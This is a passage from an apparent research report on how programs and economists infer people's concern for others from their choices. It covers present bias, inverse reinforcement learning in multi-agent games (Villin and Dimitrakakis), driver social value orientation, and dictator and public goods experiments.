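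Living systems sometimes open their boundaries to each other. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, exchanging DNA. If each opens its boundary according to its own decision rule, the DNA crosses the boundaries without violating them. Similarly, Ann can let Ben into her home without the two of them becoming one living system.

Critch contrasts this approach with functional decision theory, in which an agent counts anything that runs its decision procedure as itself. By that standard, two egoists with identical minds could be one agent, but two people who love each other and think differently would not be. Critch objects that the agent still needs boundaries between procedures to work out which ones are the same as its own.

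### Selfishness needs a "me"

Selfishness, like concern for others, needs explaining, because a utility function that ranks states of the world needs some way to identify which person in the world is "me". Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* identifies three possible ways to design an agent that cares more about itself than about others.

The agent could rank its own perceptions instead of states of the world, so that only the pleasures and pains it feels count. Its utility function could contain a detailed description of the agent from the start. Or the agent could begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

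Humans do not seem to be born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, which rules out the design that needs one. The other two designs produce agents that would want to change their own values. A comment on the post illustrates this with an egoist who is about to become two copies, one of which will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2, but the copy will also be an egoist and will take the 1. The original egoist therefore has a reason to become less selfish before being copied.

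Another commenter replied that the brain needs only a pointer, something like "the person whose brain this is". The comment compares it to a file location stored in a computer's memory, which leads to different data on a different machine. This seems to explain well how humans could be selfish without a built-in description of themselves, but it presupposes a boundary around "this person". Until that boundary is settled, it is unclear what Ann's self-interest includes. If her "me" covers the whole household, passing the benefit to Ben is the selfish choice, because 10 is more than 6.

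When λ is exactly 1, Ann could compute v(Ann) + v(Ben) without knowing which of the two people she is. At any other value, she has to know whose benefit gets the full weight.

### Several selves in one skin

A pointer to "me" must also specify how far into the future it reaches. Someone with present bias gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies the value of anything later by a factor β. (This β is unrelated to the β in the models of inequity aversion and Boltzmann rationality.) Suppose Ann's β is 0.7, and she can choose between a benefit worth 8 on Monday and one worth 10 on Tuesday.

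| When Ann chooses | Value of 8 on Monday | Value of 10 on Tuesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Wait |
| Monday | 8 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Take the 8 |

On Sunday she plans to wait, but on Monday she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Ordinary exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. It multiplies value by the same factor for each day of delay, so the relative value of the two benefits stays the same as they draw nearer.

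On Monday, Ann treats her Tuesday self much as she would treat Ben if her λ were 0.7. She would give up a benefit worth 6 so that her Tuesday self could have one worth 10, but she would not give up one worth 8. On Sunday, she cares equally about her Monday and Tuesday selves. She might lock the Monday benefit away, as a parent might stop one child from taking something that would do another more good.

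The comparison has a philosophical defence. According to the lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, Derek Parfit thought that our connection to our future selves is a matter of degree and weakens over time. Shared memories and feelings connect us to other people in similar ways. If this connection is what justifies special concern for our own future, that concern should differ less sharply from concern for others than we usually assume.

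The criteria for finding agents give different results for Ann's selves. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, Sunday's and Monday's decisions form one cluster if the model includes only what she receives each day, and two if it gives each day's self a separate overall utility. Critch's boundary encloses all of her selves together, because they share the same skin.

### Inferring what a divided person wants

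A program that doesn't account for present bias would infer from Ann's choice of the 8 on Monday that she prefers it to the 10, and would have to treat her Sunday plan as a mistake. A program that allows for a β of 0.7 can explain both the plan and the choice. The earlier benefit is worth less to her than the later one, since she planned to wait, but more than 70 per cent as much, since she changed her mind.

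Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that makes this kind of inference. They used hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

In the main example from Evans and colleagues, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. This makes little sense if she simply prefers donuts, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. They call her naive because she did not foresee that she would give in. Beth, who has similar preferences, is sophisticated because she expects to be tempted, and she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

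The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, given the person's route. Evans and colleagues gave it three episodes in which someone chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. It put the probability that the person preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the cafe as random error.

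When 50 people saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak evidence that most people would agree with the program, but it does show that many people do not simply infer that someone likes best what they choose most often. In another experiment, participants who did not know what Alice or Beth knew about the restaurants more often explained the routes by false beliefs, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, or by ordinary preferences than by temptation.

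More data may not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount future rewards in ways that make their preferences reverse over time, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

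Knowing Ann's β exactly would not settle whether a program should correct for it when reporting her preferences. Evans and colleagues treat a person's undiscounted values as their preferences, which favors what Ann wants on Sunday over what she wants on Monday. Nobody would raise Ann's λ from 0.8 to 1 before reporting what she wants for herself and Ben, because caring less about Ben than about herself is not an error. Whether caring less about Tuesday's Ann than about Monday's is an error depends on whether we regard them as one agent or two.

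## Separating own interests from concern for others in observed behaviour

Ann may help Ben because she cares about him a lot, or because helping costs her very little. An observer who knows only how often she helps him can't tell which. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the problem takes a simple form. Let d be what Ann herself gains or loses by helping, and g what her partner gains. (In her original choice, d was −6 and g was 10.) The log odds that she helps, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that she helps divided by the chance that she doesn't, are then

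log odds = d + λg.

### A second partner

Suppose Ann often has the chance to do Ben a small favour worth 2 to him, and she does it half the time. Her log odds of doing it are 0, so d + 2λ = 0. Any λ satisfies this equation if d = −2λ. Watching her with Ben for another year would only confirm that she helps him half the time, so it would not determine λ.

The observer then watches her with Carl, to whom the same favour is worth 4. She helps him 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 1, so d + 4λ = 1. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives 2λ = 1, so λ is 0.5 and d is −1. All the pairs in the table fit her behaviour towards Ben, but only this one also fits her behaviour towards Carl.

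| d | λ | Helps Ben | Helps Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 50% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| −2 | 1 | 50% | 88% |

Ann gives up the same amount whoever receives the favour, so the difference in how often she helps must come from the difference in what her partners gain. The observer needs a fair amount of data to measure the difference in how often she helps. With 100 occasions for each partner, a 95 per cent confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

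The calculation assumes that the observer knows what each partner gains. If the favour were really worth 3 to Carl, the same behaviour would give λ = 1 and d = −2. It also assumes that Ann has the same λ for everybody. If she can care about Ben and Carl to different degrees, there are three unknowns and two equations, and her behaviour would also fit λ = 1 for Ben, λ = 0.75 for Carl and d = −2. An observer could avoid this problem by watching her do Ben favours of different sizes. If λ instead depends on who has more, as in the distributional models, Ann may help Carl more often because he is poorer than Ben.

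Finally, the observer has to know how reliably Ann chooses. If β were 2, the log odds would be 2(d + λg), and the observer would infer λ = 0.25 and d = −0.5 from her choices. Her choices show that she is indifferent when her partner gains 2, whatever β is. An observer who knew that d was −1 could therefore work out both λ and β.

The term d includes anything Ann gets from helping that does not depend on who benefits, such as warm glow or relief from the pressure of an onlooker who is always there. These motives do not change the estimate of λ, but they mean that d no longer measures the material cost of the favour. For example, a d of −1 could be a material cost of 6 partly offset by a warm glow worth 5.

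### Altruism in a Markov game

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the idea of watching people with several partners to long interactions in which the observer doesn't know anyone's gains in advance. They model the interaction as a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, all the players choose actions at the same time, and the state and actions together determine the chances of each possible next state. In the terms used so far, player i's overall reward at each step is

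V(i) = v(i) + λ(i) × (the average of v over the other players in the group).

Each player cares about the others' own value, not their overall utility, so the definition of utility isn't circular. If everyone in a group of n players has λ = n − 1, they all want to maximise the group's total value. If everyone has λ = −1, their utilities always add up to zero, as in chess.

Each player's own value depends on the state and on that player's own action. Ann can therefore affect Ben's own value only by changing the state. To benefit him, she has to bring about a state in which he can gain at the next step. An observer can learn how much she cares about him only from the states her actions lead to.

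The theory assumes that players have reached a quantal response equilibrium. Each player follows the Boltzmann rule and values actions by their long-run consequences, given how the others actually behave. The players know each other's own values, and they all have the same β.

### What one group leaves open

Even an observer who knew every λ could not work out the players' own values from a single group. With S states and A actions, Ann has S × A unknown own values, one for each action in each state. Her choice frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only S × (A − 1) independent numbers and leave one number per state undetermined.

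The same ambiguity arises when a program observes one person acting alone. Suppose the program credits Ann with a pleasure of 1 whenever she enters the kitchen and a displeasure of 1 whenever she leaves it. Ignoring discounting, the two cancel over a visit, so she has no reason to behave differently. More generally, one can choose any function φ of the state and add

γ·E[φ(next state)] − φ(present state)

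to her reward, where γ is the discount factor and E takes the average over possible next states. Over time, each φ cancels against the one from the step before, which leaves only a constant that depends on where she started. This change is called potential shaping.

The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way to remove the ambiguity. If the observer knows a way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every state, the observer can infer the rest of the reward function. For a single person, this might be doing nothing. The observer would then know Ann's overall reward, but not how much of it came from concern for Ben.

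### Why a second group helps

A new partner changes what happens after Ann acts. If she puts onions on the counter, Ben may chop them, while Carl may put them back in the cupboard. In this model, her own value depends on the state and her action, not on what happens next. Any disguised version of it therefore has to include an average over what her partner does next. If that average is based on Ben's behaviour, the disguised values will predict the wrong choices when she is with Carl.

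Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this into a condition on the two groups in which the observer sees a player. A matrix built from the chances of moving between states in each group must have rank 2S − 1, where S is again the number of states. When it does, the only change to the player's expectations of future value that leaves their choices in both groups the same is adding a constant to all of them. The partners have to behave differently enough for this to hold, because two partners who always did the same thing would give the observer no more information than one.

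Their main theorem concerns n + 1 players who play in groups of n. An observer who sees each player in two groups that meet the condition can determine every λ exactly and every player's own values up to a constant. For games between two people, that takes three pairings: Ann with Ben, Ann with Carl, and Ben with Carl. According to the theorem, an observer who doesn't know the λs needs no more groups than one who does.

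To see how the proof works, suppose the observer's estimate of Ann's λ is too high. This adds a term to her reward that depends on how well her partners are doing in each state. For the model to still fit her choices, something else in it has to cancel that term, and there are three candidates.

1. Her expectations of future value can't cancel it. They can change only by a constant, and the extra term varies from state to state.
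2. Her own values can't cancel it either. They would have to fall by an amount that depends on her partners' rewards, and this amount differs between the groups. Her own values have to be the same in both. (In the small example, this is why lowering d could hide a higher λ from an observer who watched her with Ben but not from one who also watched her with Carl.)
3. The partners' own values could shrink. If the observer's λ for Ann is 1 instead of 0.5, halving Ben's own values would leave her choices unchanged. But Ben would then care half as much about his own outcomes, and his choices would be closer to random than the ones the observer sees.

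The proof, which Villin and Dimitrakakis give in full in their 2025 preprint, rules out these adjustments one at a time and then concludes that no combination of them works, which needs a separate argument. The theorem also needs a condition missing from its statement, that the partners have interests of their own. Suppose Ben only wants to help Ann, Carl only wants to hinder her, and neither has any other interests. They behave very differently, so the condition on the two groups may well hold. But their own values are zero everywhere, and multiplying zero by λ gives zero whatever λ is.

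The argument against shrinking Ben's own values depends on everyone having the same β. If Ann's β is twice Ben's and the observer thinks they are equal, her λ of 0.5 will look like a λ of 1. She acts in his interests as consistently as someone with half her β who cared about him twice as much. If all the players share an unknown β, the estimates of λ are unaffected, because changing β rescales everyone's own values together. The method therefore relies on equal β to compare Ann's gains with Ben's on a common scale. In effect, it defines a unit of own value as whatever shifts a person's log odds by a fixed amount.

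### Inferring policies before rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two methods for estimating λ and an agent's own values. Both are Bayesian, meaning they start with a probability for each possible estimate and update it using the data.

The direct method takes each candidate set of rewards, computes how the players would behave in equilibrium and checks how well this fits the data. It is slow, because the program has to find a new equilibrium for every candidate. It also needs to know which equilibrium the players would reach. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that there is only one quantal response equilibrium for given rewards, but this isn't true in general. In Hi-Lo with β = 5, there is one equilibrium in which both players almost always choose High and another in which each chooses it less than 1 per cent of the time. (The theorem is unaffected, since it starts from the choices that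 people actually make.)

Their preferred method avoids computing equilibria.

1. For each group, the program estimates the players' policies, meaning how often each player takes each action in each state. This step involves no assumption about what anybody wants. The program keeps many plausible policies instead of a single best guess.
2. The program then looks for rewards and λs under which those policies would make sense. For each candidate, it works out how a player following the Boltzmann rule would respond to the others' estimated policies, and measures how far this response is from the player's own estimated policy. The larger the gap for the worst-fitting player, the less probable the candidate.

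For Ann, the program would first estimate that she helps Ben 50 per cent of the time and Carl 73 per cent. It would then find no gap for d = −1 and λ = 0.5. The gap is about 0.08 on the method's scale for d = −2 and λ = 1, which predict that she helps Carl 88 per cent of the time, and about 0.11 for an Ann who cares about nothing.

This approach grew out of earlier work on people acting alone. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated rewards and policies as separate unknowns. A program can then learn what a person wants even if the person pursues it badly, and may find a policy that is better by the person's own standards than the one it observed. They also suggested assuming only that people are probably close to the best policy, without committing to the Boltzmann rule. The newer method still uses that rule, because its second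 step measures the gap between people and someone who follows it.

### Results from simulated games

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and five actions, and drew each player's λ at random from −5 to 5. Three of the four players took part at a time, so there were four possible groups. Each method received 200 records of play, each 1,000 steps long. For methods that could use several groups, the same total was divided among the groups.

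The table shows the average squared errors in the estimates of λ, scaled so that random guessing has an expected error of 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL (earlier method) | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL (earlier method) | – | 3.313 |

Observing several groups instead of one reduced the error of the policies-first method by a factor of about 15, and the error in own values by 86 per cent. The earlier methods can use only one group, so they should be compared with the single-group results in the right-hand column. The new methods did better there too, even though the researchers gave the earlier methods the true β and the new ones had to infer it.

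An error of 0.024 is less impressive on the scale of human altruism. If random guessing means drawing λ uniformly between −5 and 5, 0.024 corresponds to a typical error in λ of about 0.6, and the 0.352 for one group corresponds to about 2.4. An error of 0.6 is small on a scale from −5 to 5, but nearly all the Swiss students' weights lay between −1 and 1. An error of that size could make an egoist look like someone who puts more than half as much weight on a partner as on herself.

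Although one group leaves the rewards ambiguous in theory, the direct method did well with one group, presumably because its assumptions supplied the extra information. It assumed that most own values are close to a typical level. It also correctly assumed that the players followed a quantal response equilibrium, because the researchers had generated the data that way. When they replaced the first assumption with one that treated all own values as nearly equally likely, estimates of own values became no better than guesses. With four players at a time instead of three, the direct method also did worse, and its performance declined as it received more data.

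Both methods also performed poorly when the players' behaviour was almost random or almost perfect. An observer can learn little from random choices, and can learn from perfect ones which option is better but not by how much. If Ann always helped both Ben and Carl, the observer could conclude only that d + 2λ and d + 4λ are well above zero.

### An assistant for unfriendly cooks

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested whether separating λ from an agent's own value makes a program more helpful. They simulated a small kitchen, based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two of three chefs work at a time. One chef values delivering soup, another values cooking it, and the third values both. All are egoistic or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0, so a chef may block the cooking pot to hinder a colleague.

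Each program inferred each chef's values from their behaviour. The researchers then used the values inferred for the chefs' own interests to build an assistant that replaced one chef, and set its λ between −8 and 8. The remaining chef pursued only his own interests. If the program had inferred those interests correctly, an assistant with a higher λ should have left him better off.

When the policies-first method had seen all three pairs of chefs, its assistants were nearly as good for their partners as assistants built from the true values, with an error of 0.025. The error rose to 0.330 when the method had seen only one pair. MAMQL's error was 0.450, and raising its assistant's λ didn't help the partner and sometimes left the partner worse off.

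An assistant's ability to help someone is limited by how accurately it understands what that person wants. If it sees a chef block the pot out of spite and infers that he likes standing there, it may help him stand there. Raising λ makes this worse, because the assistant then tries harder to give him something he never wanted. Similarly, an assistant that mistook Ann's V for her v would keep giving her benefits to Ben.

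The test also assumes that helping the chef means serving his own interests. It scores each assistant by the chef's own value, so an assistant gets no credit for helping him act on spite. That seems right for a chef who blocks pots, but a generous chef might reasonably want an assistant to help his colleagues too.

All of these results come from simulated players who follow the model. Real people don't always know what their partners want, and their concern varies with the partner and with how the partner has treated them. Few people leave a record of 200,000 joint decisions, and some change while the observer is watching. A new colleague who doesn't help may not have learned how yet. Villin and Dimitrakakis mention players who are still learning as a case for future work. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study this case for one learner at a time in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning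 Agent* (2026). They prove that some methods recover the learner's reward function under certain assumptions about how the learner improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Drivers and cartoon helpers

Researchers have estimated concern for others from human movement too. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted self-driving cars to predict whether a nearby driver would make room for them. They described each driver by a social value orientation, an angle φ that divides the driver's concern between two people:

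V = cos φ · v(driver) + sin φ · v(other driver).

Dividing by cos φ gives the familiar formula with λ = tan φ. The angle φ is 0 degrees for an egoist, 45 degrees for someone who weighs both drivers equally, and 90 degrees for someone who cares only about the other driver. The Ring Measure questionnaire uses the same angle.

Their program estimated φ from how a car moved and updated the estimate during the encounter. It treated a merge or a left turn across traffic as a game in which each driver responds to the other. On recorded motorway traffic, including φ reduced the error in predicting human drivers' paths by 25 per cent.

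That is good evidence that φ captures something useful about drivers, but weaker evidence that it captures concern. A driver who leaves a gap may be considerate, nervous or in no hurry. A program that assumed the same own value for all drivers would attribute all of these differences to φ, just as the observer in the first example would attribute a low d to a high λ. This may not matter much for a car that only needs to predict whether there will be a gap, but it would matter if someone used φ to infer whose interests the driver wanted to serve.

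People make similar judgements when they watch strangers. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how viewers interpret short animations of two characters moving around a maze. A helper's reward is a positive multiple of what the other character can expect to achieve, minus the cost of moving. For a hinderer, the multiple is negative. The model calculates how a character with each of many possible goals would move, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain the observed movements. Its conclusions matched viewers' judgements better than those of a model based on visual cues, such as whether one character was moving towards the other.

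The multiple corresponds to λ, and the model can infer it only together with the other character's goal. Pushing someone towards a tree helps him if he wants to reach it and hinders him if he is going somewhere else, so an observer who got the goal wrong would also get the sign of λ wrong.

Later research has extended this approach to settings where every individual has goals. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that models of social inference usually treat other individuals as part of the environment. Their method instead gives each individual a reward function and expectations about the others. For example, an animal may avoid a feeding site because it dislikes the food there or because it expects a rival to get there first. The method scores each action by its long-run consequences, averaged over what the others are likely to do, then looks for rewards that make the observed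 actions score higher than the alternatives. It assumes that the animals predict each other about as well as the recorded data would allow.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and inferred different rewards for leaders and followers. They claim that these rewards are compatible with the data, but not that they are the only ones that would explain it. In this report's terms, the method estimates V. It doesn't split the rewards into own value and concern for others, because each reward can depend on where all the animals are. A follower that values being near a leader may like company, or may have learned that leaders find food.

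### When nobody knows what the other person gains

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know each other's own values, which they consider reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. But Ann can't feel Ben's enjoyment, so she has to infer it, for example by imagining herself in his place.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained artificial agents to care about each other without reading each other's rewards. Researchers usually give such agents access to the others' rewards, which is impossible outside a simulation. These agents instead learned to predict their own rewards from their own experience, then applied the same prediction to what they saw happen to the others. They used the results as inputs to familiar social preferences, including simple altruism and Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. The paper is about training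 agents and does not try to infer what people want.

In one game, five agents are in a locked room. The door opens if at least three of them pull a lever at once. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and anyone standing at the open door gets 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Selfish learners never pull the lever, because pulling only benefits others. An agent that has left through the door knows this is worth 10, so it recognises the benefit to another agent standing there. Some of the agents that used their own experience to judge others' rewards reached the full 17. In a game about sharing apple trees, agents that could read the true rewards produced more.

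When Ann imagines herself in Ben's place, she works out what she would get out of his situation. This is also what Ben would get out of it if they want the same things, but otherwise she may misjudge what he wants. For example, she brings him a salad because she likes salad, when he would rather have had cake. This differs from paternalism, since she is trying to give him what he wants. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own views and choices the false consensus effect.

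Mohamed and colleagues tried to measure the harm done when agents judge others by themselves. In a game where agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow, they made two of the five agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents that judged others by themselves could not detect this difference, but they still shared more evenly than agents that read the true rewards. The worst-off agent received 101 on average instead of 1 with simple altruism, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion.

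This doesn't show that the mistake is harmless, because no group used the information about who valued apples more. Even when everyone could read the true rewards, the two agents who valued apples more ate about as many as the others. The agents that lacked this information therefore lost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues accept that their test is inconclusive for this reason. A better test would use agents that respond to such differences when they can see them.

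The same mistake can mislead someone trying to estimate λ. Suppose Ann has d = −1 and λ = 0.5, but she assumes that the favour is worth 2 to Carl, as it is to Ben. She now helps each of them half the time. An observer who knows that Carl gains 4 will solve d + 2λ = 0 and d + 4λ = 0 and conclude that d and λ are both zero. Ann will seem not to care about anybody because she underestimates how much the favour is worth to Carl.

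Observers can also misjudge how much a favour is worth to the person who receives it. If Ann knows that the favour is worth 4 to Carl but the observer thinks it is worth 2 to everyone, her behaviour will look like favouritism, because she helps Carl more often than others for what seems to be the same gain.

Someone who can talk to Ann can distinguish ignorance from indifference by telling her what the favour is worth to Carl. If she then starts helping him 73 per cent of the time, she cared all along. Similarly, if she learns that Ben prefers cake and still brings him salad, she probably cares more about his health than about what he would like to eat.

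## What choices in experiments and markets reveal

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs from each choice and tells the players what they are, so nobody has to guess how much a favour would benefit another player. People may still give for reasons that have little to do with the recipient, such as embarrassment at keeping everything or a misunderstanding of the rules. An observer can also underestimate how much people care about others, because those who care a lot may never get a chance to show it, especially when shopping.

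### Giving under pressure

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang describe a dictator game with two options. One gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and the other gave them $5 each. About 74 per cent of dictators chose the equal split. A linear altruist, who weights the recipient's payoff by λ, would do so if λ was above 0.25, because 5 + 5λ is then more than 6 + λ.

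A second group of dictators knew that they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that the $6 option gave the recipient $5. The dictators could find out which for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent didn't. When the payoffs were in fact the same as before, fewer than 40 per cent of dictators chose the equal split.

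Anyone who cares only about payoffs and has a λ above 0.25 should accept this information. With λ = 0.3, looking is worth 10 cents on average, because it lets the dictator choose the equal split when the $6 option would hurt the recipient. A few people may have been too hurried to click, but many of those who share when they are shown the consequences seem to prefer not to know them.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List varied the choices open to dictators. In the basic game, both players had $5 and the dictator had a further $5, any part of which she could give to the other player. In this version, 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the other player, 35 per cent gave something, and when they could take up to $5, only 10 per cent did.

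Suppose Ann would give $2 in the basic game. Adding the option of taking $1 should not stop her unless she would rather take $1 than give $2. That would be an odd preference, since she would like both outcomes better than the one in between, where she neither gives nor takes. A simpler explanation is that keeping the whole $5 is the meanest choice in the basic game but looks quite decent when she could have taken the other player's money. Like Sen's guest with the last apple, she cares about what her choice means, which depends on the alternatives. A λ estimated from the basic game would be too high for the other two games.

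Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid being asked to share. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber let participants either play a dictator game with 10 units of money or take the 10 and leave. If they left, the other person never learned that there had been anything to share. About half of them left, and average sharing was roughly two thirds lower than in a group that had to play.

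The researchers then raised the amount available in the game while still paying 10 to those who stayed out. A selfish person should now play and keep everything, and a willing sharer should play and share. Yet some people who had shared when they were required to play still stayed out. They gave up money to avoid a situation in which they would have felt obliged to give. The larger sums mostly attracted people who shared little, so drawing more people into the game did not restore the earlier level of sharing.

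### A fundraiser at the door

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tested the same idea in the suburbs of Chicago. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), they sent fundraisers door to door for a local children's hospital and an out-of-state research centre. Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, saying when the fundraiser would come. Some of these flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick.

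If a flyer announces a fundraiser's visit, people who enjoy giving, whether from altruism or for the warm glow, should make sure to be home, while those who give only because it is hard to say no should go out, hide or tick a box on the flyer to decline the visit. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. Flyers with a box reduced giving by 28 to 42 per cent, and most of the lost gifts were smaller than $10. Flyers without a box did not clearly reduce giving, which suggests that some willing donors did stay in.

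To estimate the pressure in dollars, the researchers needed to know how much trouble people would go to in order to be at home or away. They ran a second experiment in which the flyers announced a survey and offered different payments for answering it. They measured how many more people opened the door when the payment was higher, and used this to convert the wish to avoid a fundraiser into a dollar amount. They estimated that refusing to give anything cost people the equivalent of $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was not.

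In the model, the pressure falls steadily as the gift grows and vanishes at $10. For the local charity, each dollar up to that point relieves 38 cents' worth of pressure. Suppose Ann values each of the first $5 she gives at 70 cents and each further dollar at 35 cents. She would give nothing if she could post her donation in private, because she values each donated dollar at less than a dollar. At the door, relief from the pressure raises the value of each of the first five dollars to $1.08, so she gives $5.

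The gift leaves her worse off than if nobody had called. She spends $5 on something worth $3.50 to her and still feels $1.90 worth of embarrassment at giving so little, for a total loss of $3.40. Refusing would have left her $3.80 worse off. An observer who took the $5 as a sign that she was glad to help would wrongly conclude that the call made her better off. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that their campaigns lowered the utility of potential donors on average. This estimate leaves out what the money did for the charities, so it does not show that the campaigns did more harm than good.

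### Kindness or confusion?

Economists have studied cooperation mainly with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund that pays everyone. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, used a typical version in which three players have 20 points each, and each point put into the fund pays every player half a point. Whoever contributes a point loses half a point overall, while the other two gain half a point each. A selfish player should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. A linear altruist should contribute everything if λ is above 0.5.

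Most people contribute something, and contributions usually fall as the game goes on. One explanation is that many players are conditional cooperators, who give when others do and become discouraged otherwise. Another is that players start out confused and gradually work out how to make money.

Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995). In one condition, he paid players according to how their earnings ranked in the group, so one player could do better only if another did worse. Contributing could not benefit the group as a whole, so anyone who still contributed had probably misunderstood. He concluded that about 75 per cent of subjects cooperated on average, and that about half of these were confused while the other half understood how to free-ride but cooperated out of kindness.

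A player also has no reason to be kind to a computer. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers and found the same types of behaviour as among people playing with each other. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the players were conditional cooperators even though nobody else could benefit from their contributions, and conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. If so, classifying people by how they play partly sorts them by how well they understood the game.

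Researchers who think most cooperation is genuine have replied by trying to remove the confusion. Granulo and colleagues told about half of their 93 students that contributing nothing would maximise their own income regardless of what the others did, and explained why. The rest got the usual instructions.

| | Told how to maximise own income | Usual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution, out of 20 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
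| Conditional cooperators | 67% | 60% |
| Free-riders | 18% | 13% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With so few people, the experiment could reliably have detected only a fall of about 3.8 points or more in the first contribution, so confusion could still account for a fair part of that contribution. The left-hand column is more informative than the comparison, because people who had just read how to be selfish still gave away 40 per cent of their points.

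In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave players more training and then compared games against humans with games against computers. This time the types of behaviour differed, and people contributed significantly more when playing with humans. They still contributed when playing with computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to social norms.

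Whether the training worked depends on how one tests it. Players had to pass a quiz before they could start. Wang and colleagues asked how much to contribute to maximise one's own benefit if the others had contributed 30, and by this measure at most 4 per cent still misunderstood the game. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the best amount for oneself depends on what the others contribute. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 per cent of the players in Wang and colleagues' second study got Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question wrong. Such players may think that their own contribution can prompt others to contribute in the same round, which would give even a selfish person a reason to contribute.

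In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues could not show that the extra training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training. Fosgaard and Wengström also read the contributions to computers as a sign that players were still confused. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

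The two camps also disagree about why contributions decline. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games and favoured the view that players learn from their own payoffs to contribute less. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could see what others gave. More than half of the players also said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves. In contrast, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players only limited information, and found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern of decline.

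The extra amount that people give to humans over computers seems a better measure of concern than the total, since a confused player gives to both. It could understate concern if people treat computers kindly out of habit, or overstate it if they worry about what other humans will think of them. Wang and colleagues' results and the gifts from Granulo and colleagues' well-informed students make it unlikely that the true amount of concern is zero. But a λ estimated from total contributions, with no allowance for error, will usually be too high.

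### Generous mistakes

People can also make mistakes even when they understand the rules. In a public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a selfish player's mistakes can only make them give more. *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice* (2015), by Cendri Hutcherson, Benjamin Bushong and Antonio Rangel, extends this point to choices where mistakes can go either way.

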